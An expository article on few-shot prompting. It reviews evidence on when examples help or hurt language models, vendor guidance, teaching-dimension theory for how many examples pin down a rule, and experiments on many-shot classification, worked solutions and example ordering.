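When a problem states its task in full, the instruction often works better without examples. DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of its R1 model, as quoted by the software vendor Datbot. Later tests on reasoning tasks mostly show the same effect. In *Absurd World* (2026), a set of reasoning problems in altered versions of the real world, a later release of R1 solved every problem without examples but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the world's rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, also did worse with examples, falling from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, but Qwen 2.5 72B stayed nearly perfect.

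*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) also found that worked solutions from datasets significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. Even solutions written by another model, which might suit a model better, left the most advanced model tested below its zero-shot score. The paper's explanation is that examples guide a model but also distract it, because it has to adapt to their style and format while solving the problem. When the model can already solve the problem, the examples only distract it.

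Choosing the examples more carefully doesn't seem to change this much. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested several methods of retrieving eight worked solutions for each problem. Strong models mostly did no better with these solutions than with none, and the solutions mainly brought the answers into the expected format. One exception was a method that selects complex examples, which slightly beat zero-shot prompting on two models when it supplied four or six examples.

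Examples often help when the task is to sort texts into categories. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared prompts with four examples to prompts with none on several classification tasks. With examples, GPT-5.2 usually improved by 1 to 3%, and by nearly 4% on detecting sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, but its score for sorting questions by type fell by about 4% when it answered directly. These gains fit with the earlier result on Amazon reviews. The word "consistently" in DeepSeek's report is too strong for tasks where convention decides the boundary between two labels.

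The gain from examples varies widely between tasks. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) tested 12 models and found that examples raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 percentage points on news topics but only 3.4 on legal text. Every model that gained on news gained less on the legal task, and Llama 3.3 70B got worse on both. An average over tasks is a poor guide to any one task, so writers need to compare the prompt with and without examples on their own task.

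If the examples do help, they may deserve more work than the wording of the instruction. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan et al., 2024) compared automatic methods for improving each. Randomly searching for a good set of examples, while leaving the instruction unoptimised, could beat the best methods for rewriting the instruction. Optimising both did better still. The examples paired questions with the model's own answers, so they were already in a style the model could produce. But the study predates reasoning models, and the more recent results on worked solutions suggest that its advice doesn't carry over to problems those models can already solve.

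### What the developers advise

In its guide for models up to Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and recommends using three to five. It says they should resemble the real inputs, cover unusual cases and be enclosed in tags that separate them from the instructions. Anthropic also recommends examples for reasoning models, and suggests including a sample of the reasoning. This last suggestion fits poorly with the experiments on worked solutions, although those experiments mostly used other companies' models.

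OpenAI's advice on examples has changed with its models. *Reasoning best practices*, which covers o3 and o4-mini and is now filed under older products, advises starting without examples. *Prompt engineering*, from the time of GPT-5.5, recommends showing a diverse range of inputs with the desired outputs. Its sample prompt for classifying product reviews has a written instruction and three examples, one of which uses a lukewarm review to show what "neutral" covers.

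OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* is more sceptical. It recommends shorter prompts, and keeping an example only if it expresses a product requirement or corrects a measured fault. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner prompts improved scores by roughly 10 to 15% and used 41 to 66% fewer tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Those prompts had fewer instructions, examples and tool descriptions, so the result doesn't show how much removing examples contributed.

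OpenAI suggests removing one group at a time and repeating the test. When the group consists of examples, this works only if the test includes inputs for which the rival rules give different outputs.

OpenAI's current guide, for GPT-6.2, has sample instructions for many kinds of behaviour but no advice on few-shot examples. For visual design, though, the company recommends giving the model a reference image because it can convey details that are hard to put into words. That is also the best reason to put examples in a text prompt.

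Google seems to recommend both describing and demonstrating. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* advises writers to accompany examples with clear instructions and to experiment with the number of examples, since too few may have no effect and too many may make the model copy them too closely. Google's guide to its Gemini models, as quoted in Airoldi's *Appendix 03*, goes further and recommends always including examples, but the experiments don't support always including them for reasoning problems.

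### When the description and the examples disagree

A writer who supplies both instructions and demonstrations can contradict themselves. For instance, the instructions might define a deadline as a specific date, while a demonstration puts "I need this today" in class A, the class for messages with a deadline. OpenAI warns that discrepancies between instructions and examples may produce poor results, but doesn't say which the model will follow.

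In the number task, models tended to fall between following the description and ignoring it. Nguyen and colleagues gave them descriptions with a precise but irrelevant mean and no warning that it might be wrong. Every model did worse than without the description. After four demonstrations, models without reasoning missed the true mean by 35 to 64 on average. A predictor that followed the description would have missed by 124, while one that averaged only the four numbers would have missed by about 30.

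Warning the model that the description may be wrong helps if the prompt also specifies what would then be true. Without that, the model can't judge whether the evidence fits the description better than the alternative. When the prompt gave a 50% chance of error and added only that the mean would then be "unknown", GPT-6 Sol with reasoning gave the description roughly half its normal weight, whatever the numbers showed. Only 10% of its answers were close to the ideal ones, compared with 90% when the prompt instead gave the range from which the mean would have come. For Opus 4.6, the share rose from 15% to 98%.

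Examples can refute a verbal instruction much faster than they can confirm it. Suppose the specific note in the folder experiment, that A messages must request a payment, has a 50% chance of being irrelevant. A single message in A without a payment request shows that the note is wrong. The same message in B fits the note, but three quarters of all the rules would also put it there, so it only raises the odds in favour of the note from 1:1 to 4:3. When the ideal prediction differed clearly from one that kept the 50% weight, Haiku 5.5's predictions were closer to the ideal in 90% of cases after two sorted messages and in 99% after four. The figures for GPT-6 Sol were 77% and 87% with reasoning, and 45% both times without.

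Real instructions rarely come with a probability of being wrong, so a writer can't use these results to predict what a model will do when an ordinary description and its demonstrations disagree. It is safer to find the disagreement before using the prompt. Anthropic suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If that colleague labels the demonstrations from the description alone and a label differs from the one in the prompt, either one of the two labels is wrong or the description has a gap that the example fills.

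### A rule for dividing the work

The evidence supports describing whatever the writer can state exactly and demonstrating the rest. For the message task, the writer should state the deadline rule in the instruction and add that tone and money don't matter. The demonstrations can then cover borderline cases, such as "as soon as you can", that the firm's staff can sort but not easily define. They may also show a format or a tone of voice. If the instruction already specifies the task fully, as a well-posed mathematics problem does, a reasoning model should get no examples unless a test on the actual task shows that they help.

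If the writer has reason to doubt an instruction, such as having inherited it, the prompt needs demonstrations even if the instruction is detailed. The most useful ones are real cases with trustworthy labels that would contradict the instruction if it were wrong. If any do contradict it, the writer should correct the instruction before using the prompt rather than leave the model to resolve the conflict.

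## How many examples it takes to rule out every rival

How many examples it takes to rule out every rival depends mostly on whether someone picks the examples or draws them at random. Suppose the message task has no instruction, the deadline rule is still the target, and the model might apply any of the twelve rules listed earlier, so the target has eleven rivals.

### Drawing examples at random

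Say the firm draws messages at random from its inbox and its staff label them correctly. A rival survives a message if it gives the same label as the target. If its label differs from the target's on a share δ of all messages, it survives one random message with probability 1 − δ, and H independent ones with probability (1 − δ)^H.

"Deadline and anger", for example, is wrong only on calm messages that name a deadline. Those are two of the eight kinds of message, so δ = 1/4 if all kinds are equally common. Ten random examples fail to rule out this rival with probability 0.75^10, or about 5.6%.

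With several rivals, the chance that at least one survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Write $N$ for the number of rivals and $\delta_{\min}$ for the smallest share on which any of them disagrees with the target:

$$P(\text{some rival survives}) \;\le\; \sum_{r}(1-\delta_r)^H \;\le\; N(1-\delta_{\min})^H$$

To keep this below a failure probability η, it is enough that

$$H \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\eta)}{-\ln(1-\delta_{\min})}$$

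The eleven rivals fall into three groups:

| Rivals | Kinds of message they get wrong | δ |
|---|---|---|
| deadline and anger; deadline and money; deadline or anger; deadline or money | 2 of 8 | 1/4 |
| all three; any of the three | 3 of 8 | 3/8 |
| always A; anger; money; anger and money; anger or money | 4 of 8 | 1/2 |

For a 5% risk of failure, the numerator is ln 11 + ln 20 = 2.398 + 2.996 = 5.394, and the denominator is −ln(3/4) = 0.2877. Dividing gives 18.75, so 19 random examples are enough.

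That is a little more than the task really requires, because the bound treats every rival as if it were as close to the target as the closest four. It also counts a case twice when two rivals survive together. The exact figure is easy to get here. Any set of messages that removes the four closest rivals also removes the other seven, so only those four matter. Adding up their separate chances of survival, then correcting for the cases where two, three or all four survive at once, gives

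$$P(\text{some rival survives}) = 4\left(\tfrac34\right)^H - 2\left(\tfrac58\right)^H - 4\left(\tfrac12\right)^H + 4\left(\tfrac38\right)^H - \left(\tfrac14\right)^H$$

This risk is 5.2% with 15 examples and 3.9% with 16, so the firm needs 16. But seven random messages rule out every rival more than half the time, and the average number needed is 7.7. Drawing equally from the two classes helps slightly, since seven messages from each leave a risk of only 3.1%.

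Someone who chooses the examples needs only the second pair from the earlier table: the polite request for a key and the angry complaint about being overcharged.

The number of rivals enters the formula only through its logarithm, so doubling it from 11 to 22 adds just two or three random examples. How closely a rival matches the intended rule matters far more. The eight kinds of message aren't equally common in real inboxes, and perhaps only one message in fifty is calm and names a deadline. That gives the rival "deadline and anger" a δ of 0.02. One calm message with a deadline is enough to remove it, but if the firm picks messages at random, it needs 149 to be 95% sure of removing even that one rival.

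### Choosing the examples

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied how few examples a helpful teacher can get away with. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min\{\,|S| : c \text{ is the only rule in } \mathcal{C} \text{ that fits } S\,\}$$

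The learner in this definition can be anyone who never contradicts the examples. Goldman and Kearns wanted to exclude private codes, such as an agreement that showing the third input means the third rule, because these would make teaching trivial.

**Thresholds.** Suppose the firm calls a message urgent if its deadline is at most some number of days away, and deadlines range from 1 to 16 days. There are 17 possible cut-offs, counting "never urgent". To teach a cut-off of five days, the teacher shows that five days is urgent and six days is not. The first example rules out every lower cut-off, and the second rules out every higher one. Two examples would still be enough if deadlines ran to a thousand days. Random examples do badly because they must include both of those exact values, and it takes 58 draws to reduce the risk of missing either one to 5%. Someone who didn't know the cut-off would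 need up to five questions to find it by asking about one deadline at a time.

**Conjunctions.** A conjunction puts a message in A only if it meets every condition on some list, where a condition can require a feature to be present or absent. If *r* of the *n* features matter, Goldman and Kearns prove that the smallest teaching set has r + 2 examples (or n + 1, if every feature matters). Their construction goes as follows:

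1. Show two A examples that agree on the features that matter and differ on all the others. Any feature that takes both values in A can't be a condition.
2. Take the first of these and change one relevant feature at a time. Each change produces a B example, which proves that this feature is a condition.

For the deadline rule, r = 1, so three examples are enough. The polite request for a key and the furious demand for 40 euros both go in A, and the thank-you note about the lamp goes in B.

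No shorter set works in general, because each B example can establish only one condition. With r − 1 B examples, someone could pick one condition that each example fails, choosing separately for each, and make a rule from just those conditions. That rule would fit every example shown but lack at least one real condition. The number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of irrelevant features. With 20 features there are about 3.5 billion conjunctions, and the teacher can single out one with three conditions using five examples.

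**All rules.** If the class contains every way of sorting the inputs, the teacher has to show every input. If one is left out, the rule that differs from the target only on that input still fits. The teacher therefore needs eight examples for the eight kinds of message, 1,024 for ten yes-or-no features, and over a million for twenty. By then the learner has nothing left to predict, so examples can specify a task usefully only if the learner already excludes most rules.

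The next table compares the three ways of counting, with a 5% risk of failure for the random draws.

| Rules the learner considers | Random examples, by the bound | Random examples, exactly | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 message rules, deadline rule as target | 19 | 16 | 2 |
| 17 cut-offs for 16 possible deadlines, five days as target | 90 | 58 | 2 |
| All 256 rules for eight kinds of message | 64 | 38 | 8 |

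The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples its hardest rule needs, and the writer may care about an easier one. In the list of twelve, the deadline rule takes two examples, but "A if the message has any of the three features" takes four, so the teaching dimension is four. The twelve rules take about 2.7 examples on average.

The gap can be much larger. Goldman and Kearns describe a class with one rule that accepts every input and, for each input, a rule that rejects only that input. A teacher can specify any of the rejecting rules with one example, the input it rejects, but has to show every input to teach the rule that accepts everything. Removing that one rule from the class lowers the teaching dimension to one. The average number of examples across rules is therefore often a fairer guide, and Lee, Servedio and Wan study it for a family of logical rules in *DNF are Teachable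 in the Average Case*.

Finding the smallest teaching set can be hard even when the set is small. Each example removes certain rivals, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together remove them all. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the same as the minimum cover problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. A simple shortcut is to keep adding the example that removes the most remaining rivals, which produces a set larger than the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor. In the message task, the angry complaint without a deadline removes eight of the eleven rivals, more than any other message, and the calm request with a deadline then removes the other three.

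### Learners who expect to be taught

A learner can manage with fewer examples if it knows that a helpful teacher picked them. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple case, adapted here to the firm. Suppose the firm sells 50 products, has recalled at most one of them, and wants messages about a recalled product in A. If there is a recall, one A message shows which product it concerns. If there isn't, ruling out a recall ordinarily takes 50 B messages, one for each product. But a learner who trusts the teacher can conclude that there is no recall after the first B message, because the teacher would otherwise have shown a message about the recalled product.

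By the same reasoning, conjunctions need only two examples, however many features there are. For most conjunctions, both examples are positive and share only the features that matter. If the firm shows just the calm request for a key by Monday and the furious demand for money by Friday, both in A, a trusting learner concludes that the deadline must be a condition, because the teacher would otherwise have left it out of one message. "Always A" also fits both messages, so a learner using logic alone can't rule it out. The reduction is largest for the rule that never puts anything in A. With ten features, ordinary teaching has to show all 1,024 inputs to convey that rule, while cooperative teaching needs two.

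Zilles and colleagues get these numbers by starting with the ordinary smallest teaching sets and repeatedly cutting each one down to a part that appears in no other rule's set. For example, the cut-off for an urgent deadline might be one, two or three days. Ordinarily, the teacher conveys the two-day cut-off by showing that two days is urgent and three days isn't. No other cut-off's smallest teaching set includes "three days, not urgent", so that example alone can stand for the two-day rule. In the same way, "one day, urgent" can stand for the one-day rule.

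Adding a correct example can make a prompt ambiguous. A prompt with both "three days, not urgent" and "one day, urgent" contains the signal for each rule, and both rules fit both examples, so the learner can't tell which signal to follow. Goldman and Mathias's older criterion for honest teaching rules this out by requiring that further correct examples never change what the learner concludes.

Zilles and colleagues also propose a more robust method, recursive teaching, which meets that criterion. The teacher first sets aside the rules that are easiest to teach, then finds the smallest teaching sets for the rest as if the easy ones didn't exist. The method also needs only two examples for any conjunction and one for any cut-off.

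It is still unknown how far cooperation can lower the count in general. In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) study non-clashing teaching, which needs the fewest examples of any method that uses a fixed batch and meets the Goldman–Mathias criterion. That number is conjectured never to exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Khazaliya and Kuske prove the conjecture for one family of rules based on networks that can be drawn without crossing lines.

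A learner's preferences, like trust, can reduce the number of examples needed. In *Preference-based Teaching* (2017), the learner ranks the rules in advance and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. If it prefers lower cut-offs, "five days, urgent" alone teaches the five-day rule. The ranking acts much like the prior in the Bayesian formula, and it can also work against the writer, as with GPT-3's preference for sentiment.

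Someone writing a prompt shouldn't rely on the model to infer the intended rule from the choice of examples. The model may have learned from textbooks and similar sources that people choose their examples for a reason, but the writer can't know what it will conclude from that. Adding one more example to rule out "always A" takes very little effort.

### Enough examples, and models that still get it wrong

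Even with enough examples to determine the rule, a language model may not work it out. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested whether models infer the rule, using rules simple enough for a computer to check every rival.

Each input in the researchers' tasks had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and was labeled HELP or HURT. A rule combined three or four conditions, such as "x1 is low or medium", and required all of them to hold, at least one, or a minimum number (two of three, or three of four). Four of the attributes never affected the label. This gave 48 rules, for which they drew random sets of 100 and 200 examples, half with each label.

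They then worked through each set one example at a time and recorded how many it took to rule out every rival. The calculation takes as given how the conditions combine, but not how many there are or which attributes they involve. Each range in the table covers the medians for the two set sizes.

| Rule requires | Median number of examples to identify it | Rivals left after 5 | After 12 | After 30 |
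|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 3 conditions | 14–16 | 1,013 | 24 | 0 |
| All of 4 conditions | 15–17 | 2,091 | 88 | 0 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 25 | 9,881 | 251 | 0 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 26–32 | 41,537 | 660 | 4 |
| Any of 3 conditions | 16–24 | 82 | 2 | 0 |
| Any of 4 conditions | 31–52 | 95 | 3 | 1 |

The rules that took the most examples to identify had some of the fewest rivals. After five examples, "any of four" had 95 rivals left and "at least three of four" had over 41,000, but ruling out the last rival took more examples for "any of four". This is again because some rivals are very close to the target. A rival that leaves out one of the four conditions differs from the target only on inputs that meet that condition and none of the others, and such inputs are uncommon.

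The label that first rules out most rivals also depends on the type of rule. A HELP example was the first to contradict 88 to 90% of the rivals when all the conditions had to hold, but a HURT example was the first to contradict over 99% when any one condition was enough. A writer whose rule is a list of alternatives should therefore include clear negatives, though positive examples are still needed to show that each alternative counts.

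When Liu and colleagues drew further sets of examples for the same rules, 72 to 96% of the variation in the number needed came from which examples they drew, and only 4 to 28% came from differences between rules. Knowing that a certain kind of task "takes 20 examples" is therefore little help in judging whether a particular set of 20 will be enough.

Determining the answer to a single query usually takes fewer examples than identifying the whole rule, because the remaining rivals may all give the same answer to that query. The median for one query was between 7 and 21 examples, depending on the type of rule and the set. About 82% of the test queries had a determined answer before the last rival was ruled out, so a prompt can seem complete on most inputs even though one wrong rule still fits its examples.

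With 100 examples, the target was the only rule left in 47 of the 48 cases, and with 200 it was the only one left in all 48. The researchers gave these example sets to four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. They asked each model to label new inputs directly and, separately, to write down the rule, which a program then applied to the same inputs. As a control, they gave the models the true rule in ordinary words, without examples. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

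| Rule requires | Direct answers from examples | Model's own stated rule | True rule given in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 72–83% | 52–63% | 87–100% |
| Any condition | 69–80% | 50–51% | 92–99% |
| At least a certain number | 67–73% | 51–53% | 76–81% |

A learner that made full use of the examples would have scored nearly 100% in the first column. The models got between a sixth and a third of the inputs wrong, even though they had several times as many examples as the median rule required. In all twelve combinations of model and rule type, a sentence stating the rule worked better than the 100 or 200 examples, which further supports describing whatever one can state exactly.

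The stated rules were barely better than guessing. No model ever listed exactly the right attributes. On average, the models named 6.6 to 7.5 attributes, nearly all of those available, though at most four mattered. An "any condition" rule with seven conditions gives HELP for practically every input, because almost every input meets at least one of them. The models were instructed in this part to list only features that matter, so a request for thoroughness doesn't explain the long lists.

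The difference between the two tests also appears on identical queries, so it isn't only that the models found different queries difficult. The stated rule gave the wrong answer on 32 to 39% of the queries that the models had answered correctly when asked directly. For Qwen, the rule changed 84 correct answers to wrong ones and 18 wrong answers to correct ones. Much the same happened on two older benchmarks. On one, which involves telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, Qwen got 96% right when answering directly and 67% with its own rule.

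So the models' direct answers don't seem to come from the rule they state when asked. If a writer asks the model "What rule are you using?", a wrong answer doesn't show that the prompt has failed, and a right answer is only weak evidence that it has worked.

### Why sufficient examples may not be sufficient for a model

The shortfall has two possible explanations, with different implications for the writer. A model may be choosing among more rules than the calculation included, in which case the examples didn't determine the answer for that model. Or it may be choosing among the right rules but failing to infer what the examples imply.

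The first explanation probably accounts for part of the errors in the direct answers. The prompt for these told the models only to follow the examples and didn't mention conditions or how they combine, which the calculation assumed was known. Seven attributes give 2,187 possible inputs, and 200 examples cover at most 9% of them. Someone who thought the rest could be labelled in any way would have no basis for predicting the other labels, as when all 256 message rules are possible.

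It can't account for the poor stated rules, because there the prompt did say how the conditions combine, and the models failed to extract information that was present. When all the conditions had to hold, telling the models which attributes mattered raised the share of stated rules equivalent to the true one from almost nothing to between 19 and 84%. For the other two types of rule, the share stayed at zero. Most models got most of the "any condition" rules right only when Liu and colleagues also supplied the permitted levels, and by then the prompt contained nearly the whole answer. Adding one wrong level to each condition lowered the success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations.

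Letting the models reason didn't solve the problem either. The researchers had them think briefly before stating the rule, or criticise and revise their first attempt. Some scores rose by a few points and others fell, including Qwen's, which dropped from 63% to 54% on rules that required all conditions. But these were 2024-era models told to reason in "a few sentences", so the result is weak evidence about current reasoning models, which could test a candidate rule against every example before answering.

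Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 rules of the "at least a certain number" type, teaching it both to state the rule and to label new inputs. On rules with new combinations of attributes, its direct accuracy rose from 64% to 98%, and the share of rules it stated correctly rose from zero to 97%. It did about as well on the other two types of rule, which it hadn't trained on. The examples had therefore contained enough information, and a small model could use it after training. The training probably helped by teaching the model which kinds of rule to expect, which gave it the hypothesis class that the calculation had assumed.

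When the researchers trained the model only to state rules, it got 96% of them right, but the accuracy of its direct answers fell to chance. Evidently, a model can have either ability without the other.

Few prompt writers will fine-tune a model, but they can do something similar by saying in the instruction what kind of rule to look for, such as "the class depends on one feature of the message". This brings the model's hypothesis class closer to the one the writer used when counting. The count is best treated as a minimum, because a prompt with fewer examples than the smallest teaching set fails to rule out at least one rival, and one with more may still not be enough for the model.

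## How many examples help real models

Researchers test how many examples a model can use by measuring its accuracy as they add more. The results depend mostly on the kind of task. Hundreds of examples can help a model sort texts into dozens of classes, but when the task is to adopt a tone or format, the first one to three provide most of the benefit. Worked solutions to reasoning problems have the least predictable effect, and adding more of them can make a model perform worse.

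### Sorting texts into many classes

GPT-3's context window limited Brown and colleagues to about 100 examples. Two papers from 2024 used many more with newer models. According to the summary in *AdapShot* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found substantial gains from hundreds of examples, and Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added more, particularly on tasks with many labels.

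In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where such gains level off. They used Banking77, a set of bank customer queries in 77 classes, which resembles the firm's sorting task on a larger scale. They gave two Llama models up to 5,390 examples, which filled the 128,000-token context window. Their companion post, *Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), has the exact scores. "Random" examples come from the whole dataset regardless of class, and "similar" ones are those closest in meaning to each query.

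| Examples in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, random | Llama 3.3 70B, random | Llama 3.1 8B, similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| 77 | 68.0% | 69.8% | 90.2% |
| 154 | 73.3% | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| 385 | 78.2% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| 3,850 | 80.8% | 88.6% | 67.8% |
| 5,390 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 53.4% |

The first 77 random examples raised the smaller model's accuracy by 25 points, the next 308 by 10, and the last 5,005 by 4. Upasani and colleagues report that accuracy plateaus at 50 to 70 examples per class. But they tested nothing between 5 and 50 per class, and 70 was the most that would fit in the prompt, so accuracy could have levelled off anywhere from a few hundred examples in total upwards. The larger model's accuracy rose with each increase in examples until the last, when it fell by 8 points.

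They also tried drawing the same number of random examples from every class, and the smaller model did far worse. It scored 30% with five examples per class, compared with 78% with 385 examples drawn without regard to class. They suggest that balanced sets contain more redundant examples. That seems unlikely, because 385 random examples also average five per class. The examples may have been arranged differently in the prompt, so the result isn't good evidence against covering every class.

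On other tasks, Llama 3.3 70B got most of its improvement from the first four examples:

| Task | No examples | 4 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.7 |
| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| Science questions, multiple choice (ARC-Challenge) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
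| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
| Translation, English to German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.5 |

The translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, and the others are percentages of exact matches. Four examples can't have added enough scientific knowledge to raise the model's score from 39% to 94%. It probably had the knowledge already and used the examples to determine what form its answers should take.

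### The same task on different models

The best number of examples can differ between models. In *QCalEval* (2026), which tests models on classifying plots from quantum experiments, five labelled examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 44.4 to 84.7. But all five versions of Qwen3.5 did best with one example and got worse with more. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's performance dropped sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more.

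In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three entailment datasets. They used 0 to 15 examples, with ten random draws of examples. They conclude that a few representative examples did as well as larger sets or better, depending on the model and dataset.

Results for real models are mixed. Of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, six did best with three examples or fewer and seven did best with 10 or 15, but many of the differences in performance were tiny. On SciTail, a set of school science sentences, three of the five models performed almost equally well with any number of examples, so which number came out best was partly luck.

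Phi-4-mini's performance, by contrast, dropped sharply on MNLI, which has three labels, when it was given up to five examples. With only one, it gave every input the same label. With 15 it reached 81%, matching Gemma 2, a model more than twice its size, so a test that stopped at five would have wrongly suggested that examples hurt Phi-4-mini.

A single example can also skew the answers. After one example labelled "neutral", 61% of Llama 3.2's answers on MNLI would have had to change to match the true proportions of the three labels, compared with 26% with no example. This is a good reason to include at least one example of each class.

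The flat curves may understate how much examples help in ordinary use. Dikaios and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the permitted labels, so a model couldn't lose points by answering in the wrong form. Entailment is also a familiar task, and the prompt described it in words, which left little for the examples to convey.

### Worked solutions to reasoning problems

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether the pattern for classification carries over to examples that include written reasoning. The prompts held up to 128 worked solutions to mathematics problems or questions about detective stories. For models without a reasoning phase, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, classification accuracy rose steadily with more examples, but accuracy on the reasoning tasks was unstable and often fell. Even Llama 3.3 70B, a large model, got worse on the reasoning tasks.

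Reasoning models did better. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently on mathematics. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 examples to 73.07% with 128, but it stayed at about 65% to 66% until the number of examples went from 64 to 128. On the detective stories, its accuracy fell from 76% to 73%. GPT-5.2 stayed at about 75% on geometry regardless of the number of examples. None of these models was compared with an empty prompt, so the results don't contradict the earlier findings that a few worked solutions can be worse than none for a reasoning model.

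Turning reasoning off while keeping the 128 examples lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73% to 66%. With reasoning on, the model wrote 24% less reasoning per problem after 128 examples than after 16. Chung and colleagues take the shorter reasoning as a sign that the model had learned procedures from the examples and had less to work out.

To test this directly, they kept every geometry problem and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%, so the models did make some use of the individual solutions. But Qwen3-8B had started from 57.6%, so it kept nearly nine tenths of its gain even when the solutions had nothing to do with the problems. Qwen3-14B kept about half of its gain.

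Other results suggest that adding reasoning examples soon stops helping. Upasani and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B examples of reasoning about graduate-level science questions. One example raised its accuracy from 49.6% to 60.9%, four gave the best score of 61.1%, and 32 gave 57.3%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the drop between four and 32 examples is seven or eight questions. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the performance of two Gemini 2.0 models on algebra tasks levelled off at about 10 examples and mostly declined beyond 50.

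Choosing examples similar to the query helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For each query, Chung and colleagues ranked the available problems by how close they were in meaning, then tried the closest and the most distant as examples. The closest worked better on Banking77. On geometry, number theory and the detective stories, they did consistently worse than both the most distant problems and an unselected set. Problems with nearly the same wording can need different methods. For example, one query concerned a right-angled triangle and the perpendicular from its right angle. The retrieved problem also involved right-angled triangles, but its solution relied on 60-degree angles, which the query didn't have.

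Models tended to do better with solutions they had written themselves than with the dataset's solutions. With 16 examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36% on geometry using its own solutions and 24% using the dataset's, even though the researchers had kept only its solutions with wrong final answers. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily. Solutions from a stronger model gave mixed results. With 16 or 32 examples, Qwen3-8B did better on number theory using Qwen3-14B's solutions than using its own, but with 128 it scored 81% using Qwen3-14B's and 89% using its own.

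### Putting worked solutions in order

The order of classification examples matters less as their number grows. Chung and colleagues shuffled the same worked solutions five times and found that order mattered more as the number of examples grew, though not in every case. On number theory, the standard deviation of scores across orders rose from 0.8 to 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B between 16 and 128 examples, but stayed below 0.9 for Qwen3-14B.

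They suspected that abrupt changes of subject were the cause, as in a textbook with its chapters shuffled. To measure this, they used a separate model to turn each example into a list of numbers $e_i$ that represents its meaning, so that a sequence of examples traces a path through space. The sharpness of the turn at example $i$ is the angle between the step into it and the step out of it:

$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i-e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}$$

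Accuracy on three kinds of mathematics problem was lower when the order of the examples had sharper turns, with a correlation of −0.55. Chung and colleagues then built a method to look for an order with short steps and gentle turns. Checking every order is impossible, so the method uses a shortcut from the travelling salesman problem, which takes less than a minute for 128 examples. Each table cell gives the accuracy with the original order, then with the smoother one.

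| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 / 81.2 | 74.7 / 78.1 | 75.4 / 80.8 | 75.8 / 76.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 / 65.6 | 65.8 / 68.3 | 65.1 / 68.9 | 73.1 / 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5 / 80.5 | 82.5 / 83.1 | 83.8 / 85.1 | 85.7 / 88.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, detective stories | 76.0 / 76.6 | 74.0 / 75.3 | 70.8 / 73.4 | 72.7 / 75.3 |

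The largest gain, 5.42 points, came from GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples. It shrank to about 1.5 points when a different model computed the representations, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The stronger evidence is that a control order, which kept related examples close together but made the turns sharp, did worse than the smooth order at every number of examples for both models on geometry and number theory. For GPT-5.2 on geometry, 16 examples in a smooth order beat 128 in the original order by more than 5 points, so it makes sense to try reordering a set before enlarging it.

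### Tone, format and conversation

A few examples can be enough to change how a model writes. A base model that receives a question may repeat it or add more questions instead of answering. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made base models behave like assistants using three example answers and a short set of written rules, a method they called URIAL. The answers open by engaging with the question, go through numbered points and end with a summary. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

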